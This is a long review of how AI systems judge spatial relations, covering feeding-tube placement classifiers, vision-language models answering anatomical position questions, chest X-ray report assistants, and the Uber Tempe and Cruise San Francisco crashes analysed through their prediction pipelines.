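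The Dice coefficient used for these figures is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. When the target is small, even a slight shift lowers the score sharply. If the experts mark the tip as a square 10 pixels wide and the model draws the same square 6 pixels to one side, the score is 40%. On a film 420 mm tall, shrunk to 512 pixels, that shift is about 5 mm. An average of 39% could come from small shifts like this, or from a model that marks the tip well on some films and misses it completely on others. Some of the low score comes from the labels, because the researchers had at first marked both ends of the visible tube as tips.

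For the line, the measure is too forgiving. Suppose a film shows 40 cm of tube, and the model traces the first 36 cm perfectly and then stops. The overlap is

2 × 36 / (36 + 40) ≈ 0.95

A displayed path can therefore score 95% and still miss the last 4 cm of the tube, the part that may determine whether feeding is safe.

The verdict could be much better than the tip outline because it barely depended on the outlines. Given the film alone, the classifier already had an AUC of 0.982. Adding the outline of the line raised this to 0.9996, and adding the tip as well gave the reported 0.997. The second network always receives the original film, so it can base its verdict on anything in the image. A well-traced line beside the verdict "correct" helps a doctor check the tube, but it doesn't show that the model based its verdict on the tube's path. Park and colleagues found that heatmaps from the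 model sometimes highlighted printed text or the edges of the film, and they suspect that irrelevant features influenced it.

At a third hospital with a different mix of scanners, the AUC fell to 0.923. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on correct and misplaced tubes, fell from 98.8% to 83.9%. A newer system by Moon and colleagues, included in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, produced better outlines but had the same problem. Its overlap was 0.866 on films from its own source and 0.794 on outside films, and its AUC for position dropped from 0.972 to 0.848.

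### A coiled tube that the model passed

In the December 2025 pilot, Park and colleagues ran the two-stage model unchanged on 135 consecutive films from one hospital. Two doctors agreed that 128 of the tubes were safe for feeding and seven were not. The model passed 123 of the 128 safe tubes (96%) and flagged six of the seven unsafe ones (86%), so five of its 11 alerts were false. With so few unsafe tubes, the true detection rate for them could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

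The unsafe tube that the model classed as safe had coiled, but its tip appeared below the junction of the gullet and stomach. The model had outlined the tube correctly. Park and colleagues think it relied on the height of the tip and was trained on too few coiled tubes. They describe the error as potentially fatal because feeding through a coiled tube can send feed into the lungs.

In the five false alarms, the tube was in the right place but the traced path stopped midway, probably because the spine hid part of the tube. A doctor comparing the traced path with the X-ray could have caught both kinds of error. Park and colleagues therefore recommend a manual review whenever the displayed path loops or widens, however high the model's score.

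The pilot may not have been a test at a new site. According to the pilot paper, some of the training films came from the same hospital, but the earlier paper lists that hospital's films only as an outside test set.

### A trial of real-time alerts

None of these studies shows whether patients do better, though an alert could get a dangerously placed tube noticed sooner. At the pilot hospital, doctors took an average of 75.6 minutes after the X-ray to confirm a tube's position.

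A Taiwanese team plans to test this in the trial of alerts mentioned in the previous section. The team's 2025 protocol describes a cluster randomised trial that assigns whole intensive care units, rather than individual patients, and includes 18 units at three hospitals. In every unit the software checks chest films for misplaced breathing tubes, misplaced feeding tubes and pneumothorax, but only doctors in the alert group can see the results. The feeding tube program is the one from the 2024 study.

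The main outcome is death in hospital from any cause. The researchers will also compare deaths from respiratory causes, length of stay, costs, and the time staff take to detect and reposition a misplaced tube. The 2025 protocol contains no patient results. Data collection is scheduled for January 2026 to December 2027, so full results are not due before 2028.

The trial may be too small to answer its main question. The researchers calculated that 10,900 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 28% to 25%. However, patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. The usual correction divides the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per unit and *ρ* is the correlation between patients in a unit. With about 606 patients per unit and the protocol's *ρ* of 0.01,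 the divisor is

1 + 605 × 0.01 ≈ 7

The 5,450 patients in each group then count as only about 770 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the fall is closer to 40% than to 80%.

A fall of three percentage points would also be surprisingly large. In one series cited by Chhetri and colleagues, feeding tubes entered the airways of 3.2% of patients and 0.5% died as a result. Preventing every such death would lower mortality by half a percentage point, so the other 2.5 points would have to come from alerts about breathing tubes and pneumothorax. The researchers acknowledge that deaths in intensive care may be unrelated to chest X-ray findings. After a pilot phase, they may change the main outcome, for example to the time taken to detect a misplaced tube. An effect on detection time would be easier to find, but it would be weaker evidence that patients benefit.

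### AI as the only check

Chhetri and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to use AI as the only check on a feeding tube's position. They support using it to help trained readers, but want large prospective studies at several hospitals before guidelines allow it to replace those readers.

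## How vision-language models judge position in medical images

The tube-checking programs in the last two sections each do one job, while a vision-language model (VLM) can take any question about position. But human anatomy is so predictable that the model may answer from the medical text it has learned rather than from the image.

### Two organs on a rotated slice

Wolf and colleagues designed a test called MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning), in which remembering where organs usually sit does not help. They took 4,878 slices from two public collections of abdominal CT scans and used a segmentation program to outline the organs, bones and blood vessels. On each slice they picked two structures at least 50 pixels apart and asked yes-or-no questions about whether one was above, below, to the left of or to the right of the other. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores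 50%.

They also rotated and flipped the slices at random. On a normally displayed slice, the liver is almost always on the left of the picture, and a model could learn that from text alone. After a turn or flip, the liver can be on any side, and only the image shows which. They instructed the models to answer from the image and not from prior knowledge of anatomy.

In some versions of the test, Wolf and colleagues marked the centres of the two structures with numbers, letters, or a red and a blue dot. They wanted to know whether these markers would help, since a segmentation program could place them automatically in a hospital.

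On slices without markers, all four models scored about 50%. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral's Pixtral, Meta's Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek's Janus Pro. They are old (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024), so the scores do not show what the best current models can do. The follow-up tests still help explain why a model fails at such a simple question. It might not find the kidney, might find both organs but compare their positions wrongly, or might barely use the image.

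### Answers from the textbook

Wolf and colleagues scored the left-right answers by both of their standards, the image as shown and the usual anatomy.

| Model | Left-right answers that matched the image | Left-right answers that matched textbook anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

The first column cannot distinguish a model that guesses from one that recites anatomy. After the random turns and flips, the textbook answer matches the image only about half the time, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score about 50% on the image, just like a coin. It would score 100% on the textbook. GPT-4o's 75.7% lies between the two. If it gave the textbook answer to a share *p* of the questions and guessed the rest, then

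*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.757

and *p* is about 0.51. GPT-4o may not have worked that way, but its scores look like those of a model that recites anatomy half the time and guesses the other half.

When the question named both the organs and their markers, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", the best model reached only about 60% accuracy. Wolf and colleagues then removed the organ names and asked "Is the letter A below the letter B?" about similarly marked slices. GPT-4o's accuracy rose above 85%. Pixtral did best with the coloured dots, and passed 75%.

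The markers had already shown where both organs were, so a failure to find the kidney cannot explain the low score on the first wording. GPT-4o could compare two positions on a CT slice, but it was much less accurate when the question contained words with strong anatomical associations. The second wording is also easier because it requires reading two letters and no knowledge of anatomy, so a score of 85% doesn't show that GPT-4o could find a kidney on an unmarked slice.

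One result fits less well with the explanation that models rely on recalled anatomy. The standard display of slices swaps left and right, so the textbook answer to a left-right question is normally wrong when judged by positions in the image. A model that followed the textbook should therefore score below 50% on these slices. Wolf and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Pixtral scored above chance where the image and the textbook agreed, as expected, but at chance in all other orientations. Recalled anatomy probably explains much, but not all, of GPT-4o's behaviour.

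The evidence is weaker for Pixtral, whose textbook score was only 57.4%, and Wolf and colleagues do not extend the explanation to Janus Pro or Llama 3.2. Those two models still did poorly when the researchers replaced the CT slices with white images showing only two markers. A model that often cannot tell which of two markers is higher will fail on a CT slice whether or not it has learned any anatomy.

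### Patients with unusual anatomy

In ordinary use, a model that relies on textbook anatomy would appear to be good at judging position. Radiologists describe left and right from the patient's point of view, and most patients have their organs in the usual places, so the remembered answer is usually correct.

Relying on textbook anatomy fails for patients whose organs are mirrored, have moved after surgery or have been pushed aside by a tumour. Suppose that one scan in 1,000 shows a reversed liver and stomach. A model that always gives the textbook answer would score 99.9% on a test set drawn from ordinary patients, but it would get the reversed scan wrong, where checking the image matters most. The Scottish feeding-tube classifier similarly did badly when part of a patient's stomach lay above the diaphragm.

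A misplaced finding can also lead to treatment in the wrong place. Wolf and colleagues cite operations at the wrong level of the spine, procedures on the wrong side of the body, and cases where radiologists did not recognise how close a tumour was to a blood vessel.

### Newer models and whole scans

A radiologist scrolls through hundreds of slices to read a CT scan, and some spatial relations appear only across several slices. *Lost in Volume* (Monon, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight medical VLMs that take the whole scan as input. Its benchmark, CT-SpatialVQA, has 9,077 questions about 1,601 scans. The questions cover side, height, depth, distance from the midline, containment and how far a finding extends.

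GPT-4o turned radiologists' written reports into questions with short answers, and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discarded any question-answer pairs that the reports did not support or that did not concern position. People then checked 12% of the remaining pairs and agreed with 95% of those they checked. During the test, the VLMs received the scan and the question but not the report, and three language models voted on whether each answer was right.

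The eight models averaged 34% accuracy. The best, CT-Chat, reached 43.7%, and Google's MedGemma 1.5, a 2026 model, reached 38.2%. The models were less accurate at judging relative height and depth than at judging whether something was central or peripheral. This would make sense if they combined slices poorly, since height on a CT scan runs from slice to slice.

These lower scores cannot be compared with the 50% on MIRP, because MIRP's questions allow only "yes" or "no", while CT-SpatialVQA asks for a phrase, and its reference answers average eight words. Guessing would not reach 50% on CT-SpatialVQA. The scoring may also favour long answers, because they give the judges more to match. CT-Chat, MedEvalKit and MedGemma wrote longer answers than most of the others and took the top three places, though they may simply be better models.

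Monon and colleagues suspect that the models rely on prior knowledge here too. Their benchmark supports this suspicion less directly than MIRP does, because it has no flipped scans on which relying on the usual anatomy would give the wrong answer. They also tested only models with openly available code, so the results don't show how well the strongest commercial models would do.

On chest X-rays, newer models score much higher. *CARE-X* reports results on ReXVQA, a set of 41,007 questions about chest X-rays. Its model answered 88.3% of the location questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for MedGemma, and about 75% of the questions about geometry, such as size. The last stage of training, which rewarded correct answers, improved every other category, but geometry scores fell slightly. The researchers suggest this happened because the reward was all-or-nothing, so an approximately right description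 earned nothing. On ordinary films from ordinary patients, a model can also get some answers right by relying on typical anatomy rather than the image.

### Everyday pictures

VLMs do far better with simple relations in everyday pictures. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the VLMs they tested scored over 90% on basic spatial relations within a single image. An older model, BLIP2, scored 46.8%. So current models can usually tell where two objects are relative to each other in a picture, which agrees with GPT-4o's result on lettered CT slices.

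Two differences could explain why position is harder to judge in medical images than in everyday photos. First, cups and chairs are easy to recognise, while organs on a CT slice are grey shapes that vary from one slice to the next. Second, a model has to use the image to tell which side of a plate a cup is on, but it can guess the positions of the liver and stomach from their names, because each organ is usually on the same side of the body.

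The high scores on everyday pictures did not carry over to harder spatial tasks. Deng and colleagues also showed models two photographs of the same scene and asked how the camera had moved between them. On a scale where random answers score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1, people scored 0.91 and the best VLM, GPT-5, scored 0.66. Swapping the photographs reverses the correct answer, but GPT-5 reversed its own only 59.7% of the time. Most of the other models were near or below the 50% expected by chance.

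GPT-5 averaged 0.90 when the camera moved in only one way, but scored just 0.46 when the camera rolled, which rotates the picture in its own plane. MIRP rotated its CT slices in the same way. The two tests measure different things, but both suggest that a model that handles upright pictures may not handle rotated ones.

Some models may lose the relation described in the text before they use the picture. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed single words in captions, for example from "on" to "beneath", and tested whether the internal activations of the model CLIP reflected the change. CLIP condenses each caption into one list of numbers. That list kept 94% as much information about a changed colour as a plain count of the caption's words, but only 19% as much about a changed relation. The activations for the relation word still identified it almost perfectly,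 so CLIP lost the information when it condensed the caption.

This is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-4o's errors on MIRP. "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" and "Is the letter A below the letter B?" contain the same relation word, and GPT-4o usually answered the second correctly. Garg and Shani also changed only captions, so their experiment does not show that word associations override what is in an image. The best evidence that they do is still the jump in accuracy when Wolf and colleagues removed the organ names.

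### A report assistant for lines and tubes

Hospitals are more likely to use VLMs to draft whole reports than to answer single questions. A draft for an intensive care patient has to include where each tube and line ends and whether that position is acceptable.

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, built MAIRA-X, an assistant for chest X-ray reporting, at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. They trained it on 81% of a set of about 2.4 million chest X-ray studies with their reports. The model receives the current front and side views, the previous front view, the previous report and the reason for the examination. It then writes the findings, including nine types of device such as breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters in large veins.

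The model learned about placement from the wording of past reports, by learning which images go with phrases such as "tip in the mid trachea". In this kind of training, nobody marks the tip of a tube or the carina, and the model never has to produce a distance. Sharma and colleagues made three changes to account for devices. They shrank the whole film instead of cropping its centre, so that the ends of tubes stayed in view. They explicitly asked for lines and tubes in the prompt. Because only 7.7% of the devices in the reports were misplaced, they also showed the model the studies with misplaced devices twice as often.

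The placement score measures how often the draft and the original report agree on the devices that appear in both. GPT-4o first extracted from each text every device's type, side, tip location, placement and change since the last film. Radiologists helped sort 67 possible tip locations into correct and incorrect ones, so "mid trachea" counts as a correct place for a breathing tube.

GPT-4o filled in these forms well, scoring 0.92 out of 1 for placement on 115 reports that three senior radiologists had checked. But the method tests whether the draft agrees with another text, and neither text needs to contain a measurement. If the original report missed a misplaced tube, a draft that correctly mentions it gets a lower score. This matters because reviewers found at least one error of some kind in about 15% of the original reports.

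Sharma and colleagues therefore also asked nine radiologists to review drafts and original reports for 600 studies without knowing which were which. Three radiologists read each report. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the drafts and 3.0% of the originals, but more than 80% of the errors flagged were flagged by only one of a report's three reviewers. When the three most senior radiologists reconsidered every error that anyone had called critical, the rates fell to 3.1% for the drafts and 1.2% for the originals. The rate for drafts therefore went from about one and a half times the rate for originals to about two and a half times.

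Those rates cover everything in a report, including diseases and medical devices. Devices accounted for about 43% of the critical errors in drafts and originals combined, and 32% of the minor ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is weak at detecting misplaced devices, which they attribute partly to the small number of examples in the training data. They advise radiologists to check every stated placement on the image. The study did not test whether a fluent draft makes radiologists less careful, so it is unknown whether busy radiologists would do this.

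### Abnormal placement in CARE-X

*CARE-X* tests abnormal device placement more directly. Its model lists the devices on a film, then judges each one, and the film counts as abnormal if any device is judged abnormal. The model can reply in words or use a classification head, a small added network that gives a probability. A hospital can use the probability to set how readily the system raises an alert.

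The researchers compared their model with two other medical VLMs on 560 films from RANZCR, a public collection that covers breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CARE-X, classification head | 78.3% | 63.9% |
| CARE-X, answer in words | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| MedGemma | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| CheXOne | 18.0% | 96.0% |

If a program raised alerts at random, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 100%, however many alerts it raised. MedGemma's add up to 99.7%, so it was no better than chance on this task. The classification head was clearly better, but it still missed more than a fifth of the abnormal films and wrongly flagged more than a third of the normal ones. Its training data included 25,368 other films from the same collection, an advantage that a system newly installed at a hospital would not have.

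A second test used films from a heart intensive care unit at Narayana Health, a hospital network in India. Of 869 films with a device, 38 showed abnormal placement. The classification head caught about 25 of the 38 (a sensitivity of about 66%) and raised about 190 false alarms (a specificity of 77%), so only about one alert in nine was right. With only 38 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 49% to 80%. The researchers also chose the alert threshold on these same films, which tends to overstate performance. CheXOne caught almost none of the misplaced devices.

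The rule for combining devices makes false alarms more common for the sickest patients, who tend to have more devices. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of well-placed devices, and that its errors are independent. A film with one well-placed device then has a 10% chance of a false alarm, but a film with three has a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The first step, listing the devices, can also cause errors, because the model never checks a device it failed to list.

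The same question, "Is the placement abnormal?", also covers devices with very different rules. A breathing tube is judged by how far down it sits, and a central line by which vein it ends in. The classification head gives one probability for each device but no distance or path, so a doctor cannot see which rule the device supposedly broke.

### Handing the measurement to other programs

Some diagnoses depend on whether a measurement exceeds a limit, and a VLM that only produces words cannot reliably take that measurement. For five such diagnoses, *CARE-X* describes a system in which a small general-purpose VLM, Qwen3-VL, calls other programs to take the measurements. The five, which do not include tube placement, are an enlarged heart, a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and enlargement of three parts of the aorta.

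To check for an enlarged heart, one program outlines the heart and lungs, and others measure the heart's width and divide it by the chest's width. The heart counts as enlarged if the ratio is at least 0.50 when the X-ray beam entered through the patient's back, or at least 0.55 when it entered through the front, which magnifies the heart. The VLM receives the ratio and writes the diagnosis. The ratio doesn't depend on pixel size, unlike a tube's distance from the carina, which has to be in centimetres.

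Without these programs, Qwen3-VL called most hearts enlarged, even when the researchers gave it a second image with the heart and lungs outlined. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity only 21%. With the programs, both were above 90%. The programs raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are right, by an average of 43.6 percentage points across the five conditions. Excluding one condition with only seven films, the average gain is about 37 points.

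The gain is smaller against a stronger model. Qwen3-VL with the measuring programs had an F1 score of 96% for enlarged hearts, compared with 92% for CARE-X, a model trained on chest X-rays, when it received the outlines but no measurements.

The near-perfect results are also partly circular, because the researchers created the answer key by applying the same measuring method and limits to the same films. A high score therefore shows that the VLM called the right programs and reported their results correctly, but not that the programs had measured the heart correctly.

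Another test avoids this problem. It used X-rays from 122 Narayana patients whose CT scans had confirmed an enlarged aorta or a related abnormality. Qwen3-VL recognised 97 of them from the X-ray alone, 102 with outlines and 115 with the measuring programs. Because every patient had an abnormality, the test cannot measure the false alarm rate, and a program that called every X-ray abnormal would have scored 122.

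Each step can still introduce errors. If the program that outlines the organs makes a mistake, the ratio will be wrong too, and the researchers did not check the outlines on the Narayana films. The VLM may also misjudge which way the beam entered and apply the wrong limit. Specificity for a widened mediastinum was 75% when the VLM judged the view itself and 99.5% when the researchers supplied it, as they did for the main results.

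Even when the measurement is correct, the VLM sometimes compares it wrongly with the limit. For example, it described a ratio of 0.51 as at least 0.55. Such errors happened close to the limits, where diagnosis is already least certain. One line of ordinary code could make the comparison without error.

*RadAgents* gives a related reason for using separate programs. In many VLMs, the encoder processes the image once and all further reasoning happens in text, so the model cannot go back to the image to measure something or check a detail. RadAgents divides the work among seven AI agents. Five follow a checklist that radiologists use (airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, everything else), one assigns the questions, and one combines the results.

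Besides the tube-to-carina measurement described earlier, RadAgents uses a script to check whether the tip of a feeding tube lies inside the outline of the stomach. This check is closer to the clinical question than a general "abnormal" label, but on its own it would miss coiling in the gullet if the tip still reached the stomach.

When a system uses several programs, they can disagree. In a test of *RadAgents* on 100 cases, the programs' results conflicted in 38. The agent that combines the results looks up similar past films to decide between them. It resolved 17 of the 38 conflicts with the standard model and 23 with a larger one. Retrieving more past films helped in some cases but misled the agent in others.

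The combining agent also cannot send a bad outline back for correction, though it can give the result less weight if, for example, a program has traced a monitor wire instead of the breathing tube. The system does save every outline and measurement, so a doctor who doubts the stated distance can look at the trace and find the mistake.

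## How driving systems predict from relations, and two crashes where this failed

The medical systems described so far judge relations in still images. A driving system also has to forecast where other road users will go, which engineers call path prediction.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as on mapped streets in good weather. In a modular system, separate programs each do one step and pass on the result, as in the chains of programs that measure breathing tubes.

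### From an object to a predicted path

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published one of the most detailed public accounts of such a chain in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report covers the driving system in an Uber test car that killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

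Uber's car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The software tracked each object across readings to calculate its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). Up to this point, the software needed only the object's position relative to the car.

The software used an object's relation to the road to assign it a likely goal. It generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. For pedestrians, it used their distance from a crosswalk, and gave no explicit goal to those away from one. It also gave no goal to objects labelled "other", which it treated as stationary.

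The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths. If any of these crossed the car's own path, the car adjusted its speed or steering, or began to avoid a collision. An "other" object counted as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's way.

The software guesses an object's goal from context. Most vehicles in a lane follow it, so the guess is usually right, but it can be wrong even when the software has located the object exactly.

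### Learned predictions and end-to-end systems

Current systems leave more of this chain to learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless taxi system built around one large model with two parts. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions, and the other is a VLM for scenes that need more complex reasoning. Jones's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) reports that Waymo uses both kinds of processing to predict what other road users will do.

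Some models also predict several road users' paths together. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents Waymo's MotionLM, which treats paths like sentences made up of small movements and can predict them jointly. If a cyclist swerves around an opening car door, a joint prediction can include the driver behind braking in response. A model that predicts each path separately cannot directly represent this link between the two paths.

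An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into a planned path, without hand-written intermediate goals. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla scrapped its older code for this design. Waymo's EMMA model also turns camera data directly into a planned path, but it can output the detected objects and the road layout too. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end model is risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that use such models.

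An end-to-end network can learn to assume that vehicles follow their lanes, even without a written rule, from data in which nearly all vehicles do. If the network outputs only a planned path, investigators also have fewer intermediate results to examine than they had after the Tempe crash.

### The Tempe log

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no crosswalk. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

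The NTSB published the changes in her label and predicted path:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
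| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate speed or direction from one position, so its new prediction was usually "static".

When the label stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the software could use a goal and a little history to predict the woman's path, but the goal was wrong. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it, so the software predicted that she would move up the lane next to the SUV, but she was walking across that lane towards the SUV's lane.

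A simple calculation shows how much the discarded history could have told the system. Suppose that she walked at a steady 1.4 metres per second and that each lane was 3.6 metres wide. Between the first detection and 3.9 seconds before impact, she would have moved about 2.4 metres sideways. According to the NTSB, she had just entered the next lane at that point. Continuing at the same speed for 3.9 seconds would take her

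1.4 × 3.9 ≈ 5.5 metres

further, across the next lane and almost 2 metres into the SUV's. A program that kept her earlier positions and simply extended the line could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. By contrast, in the 0.3 seconds for which the software had by then held the label "vehicle", she would have moved only about 40 centimetres, which is little to judge a direction from.

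At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the SUV's lane and the software had again labeled her "other". It planned to steer around her on the right, which would have worked if she had been standing still. But she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the SUV no longer had room to pass.

### What the missing crosswalk changed

Accounts differ on whether the system could label someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, attributes the missing pedestrian label to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats this explanation beside the log. On their own, these passages suggest that the software applied the label only to people near crosswalks.

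The final report's analysis states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, meaning crossing where the law doesn't allow it. Both documents also say that the software could use the observed speed of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk to predict their path, as long as it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. This contradicts the reading that the system could never label such people as pedestrians, because the prediction depended on that label.

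The system therefore most likely had the label available but never applied it to this woman. Because there was no crosswalk, even a correct label would not have led the system to assign her the goal of crossing, but if that label had stayed stable, the system could still have made a prediction based on her movement. The reports do not establish why the classifier kept switching between the other labels, though the bicycle she was pushing may have contributed.

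Uber knew that its cars would encounter people crossing away from crosswalks. The cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained the operators for such encounters. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risk of its system's known limitations.

### One second without braking

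The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, while the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent the collision. If braking could only make the collision less severe, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

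Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking would have taken 7/5, or 1.4 seconds. That is longer than the 1.2 seconds left. Ignoring any lag in the brakes, building up at this rate for 1.2 seconds would reduce the speed by

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

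or about 8 mph, from 43 mph to 35 mph. With the higher limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted, the speed would have fallen to about 27 mph. A slower impact might have been less harmful, but avoiding it within those braking limits required an earlier prediction.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo believed the two sets of radars would interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own braking switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably shows the system at its best.

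### Probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to records, her account was streaming a television programme at the time. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

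The investigators also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Because the system failed to predict the pedestrian's path, avoiding the crash depended on whether the operator was watching, although this failure was not the official probable cause.

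Before it resumed public road tests in December 2018, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The software could also now predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the braking delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's own warning and braking systems on. Each car now had two operators and a top testing speed of 25 mph.

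Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path correctly and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself on a crash it already knew about. The new version also included other changes, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history and how much from better classification.

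### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs it from two reports that Cruise commissioned. One is the engineering firm Exponent's technical analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

On the night of 2 October 2023, the taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was in the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, walking against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the taxi.

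Unlike Uber's system, the taxi's software had classified and tracked the woman correctly up to that point. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would leave the taxi's lane before the taxi arrived. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane.

Koopman criticises that acceleration. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe. It is debatable whether the taxi broke the law, since the wording allows alternatives to slowing down. But correctly predicting that the lane would be clear was not enough to decide how the taxi should approach someone in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react if anything went wrong.

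The software also failed to consider a relation between two other road users. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, and the Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path conflicted with the taxi's own, but did not consider that the woman and the Nissan might collide.

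### Could the taxi have stopped?

The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment a braking command could have prevented contact. The taxi sent its first steering and braking commands about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with the distances. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, when the taxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, or 7.9 metres per second, and was roughly 23 metres from the point of impact. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of

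7.9² / (2 × 23) ≈ 1.4 metres per second squared

which is gentle braking. Even with half a second lost to recognising the danger, the taxi could have stopped without braking hard.

A human driver would have had more trouble. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of more than 2.9 seconds. Koopman objects that Exponent switches between comparing the taxi with a highly capable robot, an immature one and a human driver. Slow human reactions are a weak defence here because the industry often cites fast reactions as an advantage of automated cars.

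Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Predicting where she would land may well have been impossible, but the taxi could have slowed down without that prediction. Koopman argues that a collision involving a pedestrian in the next lane should itself count as a serious risk, because nobody can predict how it will unfold.

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

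After the impact, the taxi had to either stay where it was or pull out of traffic. Cruise's software selected the response based partly on which side of the vehicle had been hit. It determined the side from the other object's tracked position just before the impact.

The woman was on the ground in front of the taxi, but the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. Only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software had no consistent track of her and used a position that placed her beside the taxi. It therefore classified the frontal impact as a side impact, which called for a less drastic response.

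The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

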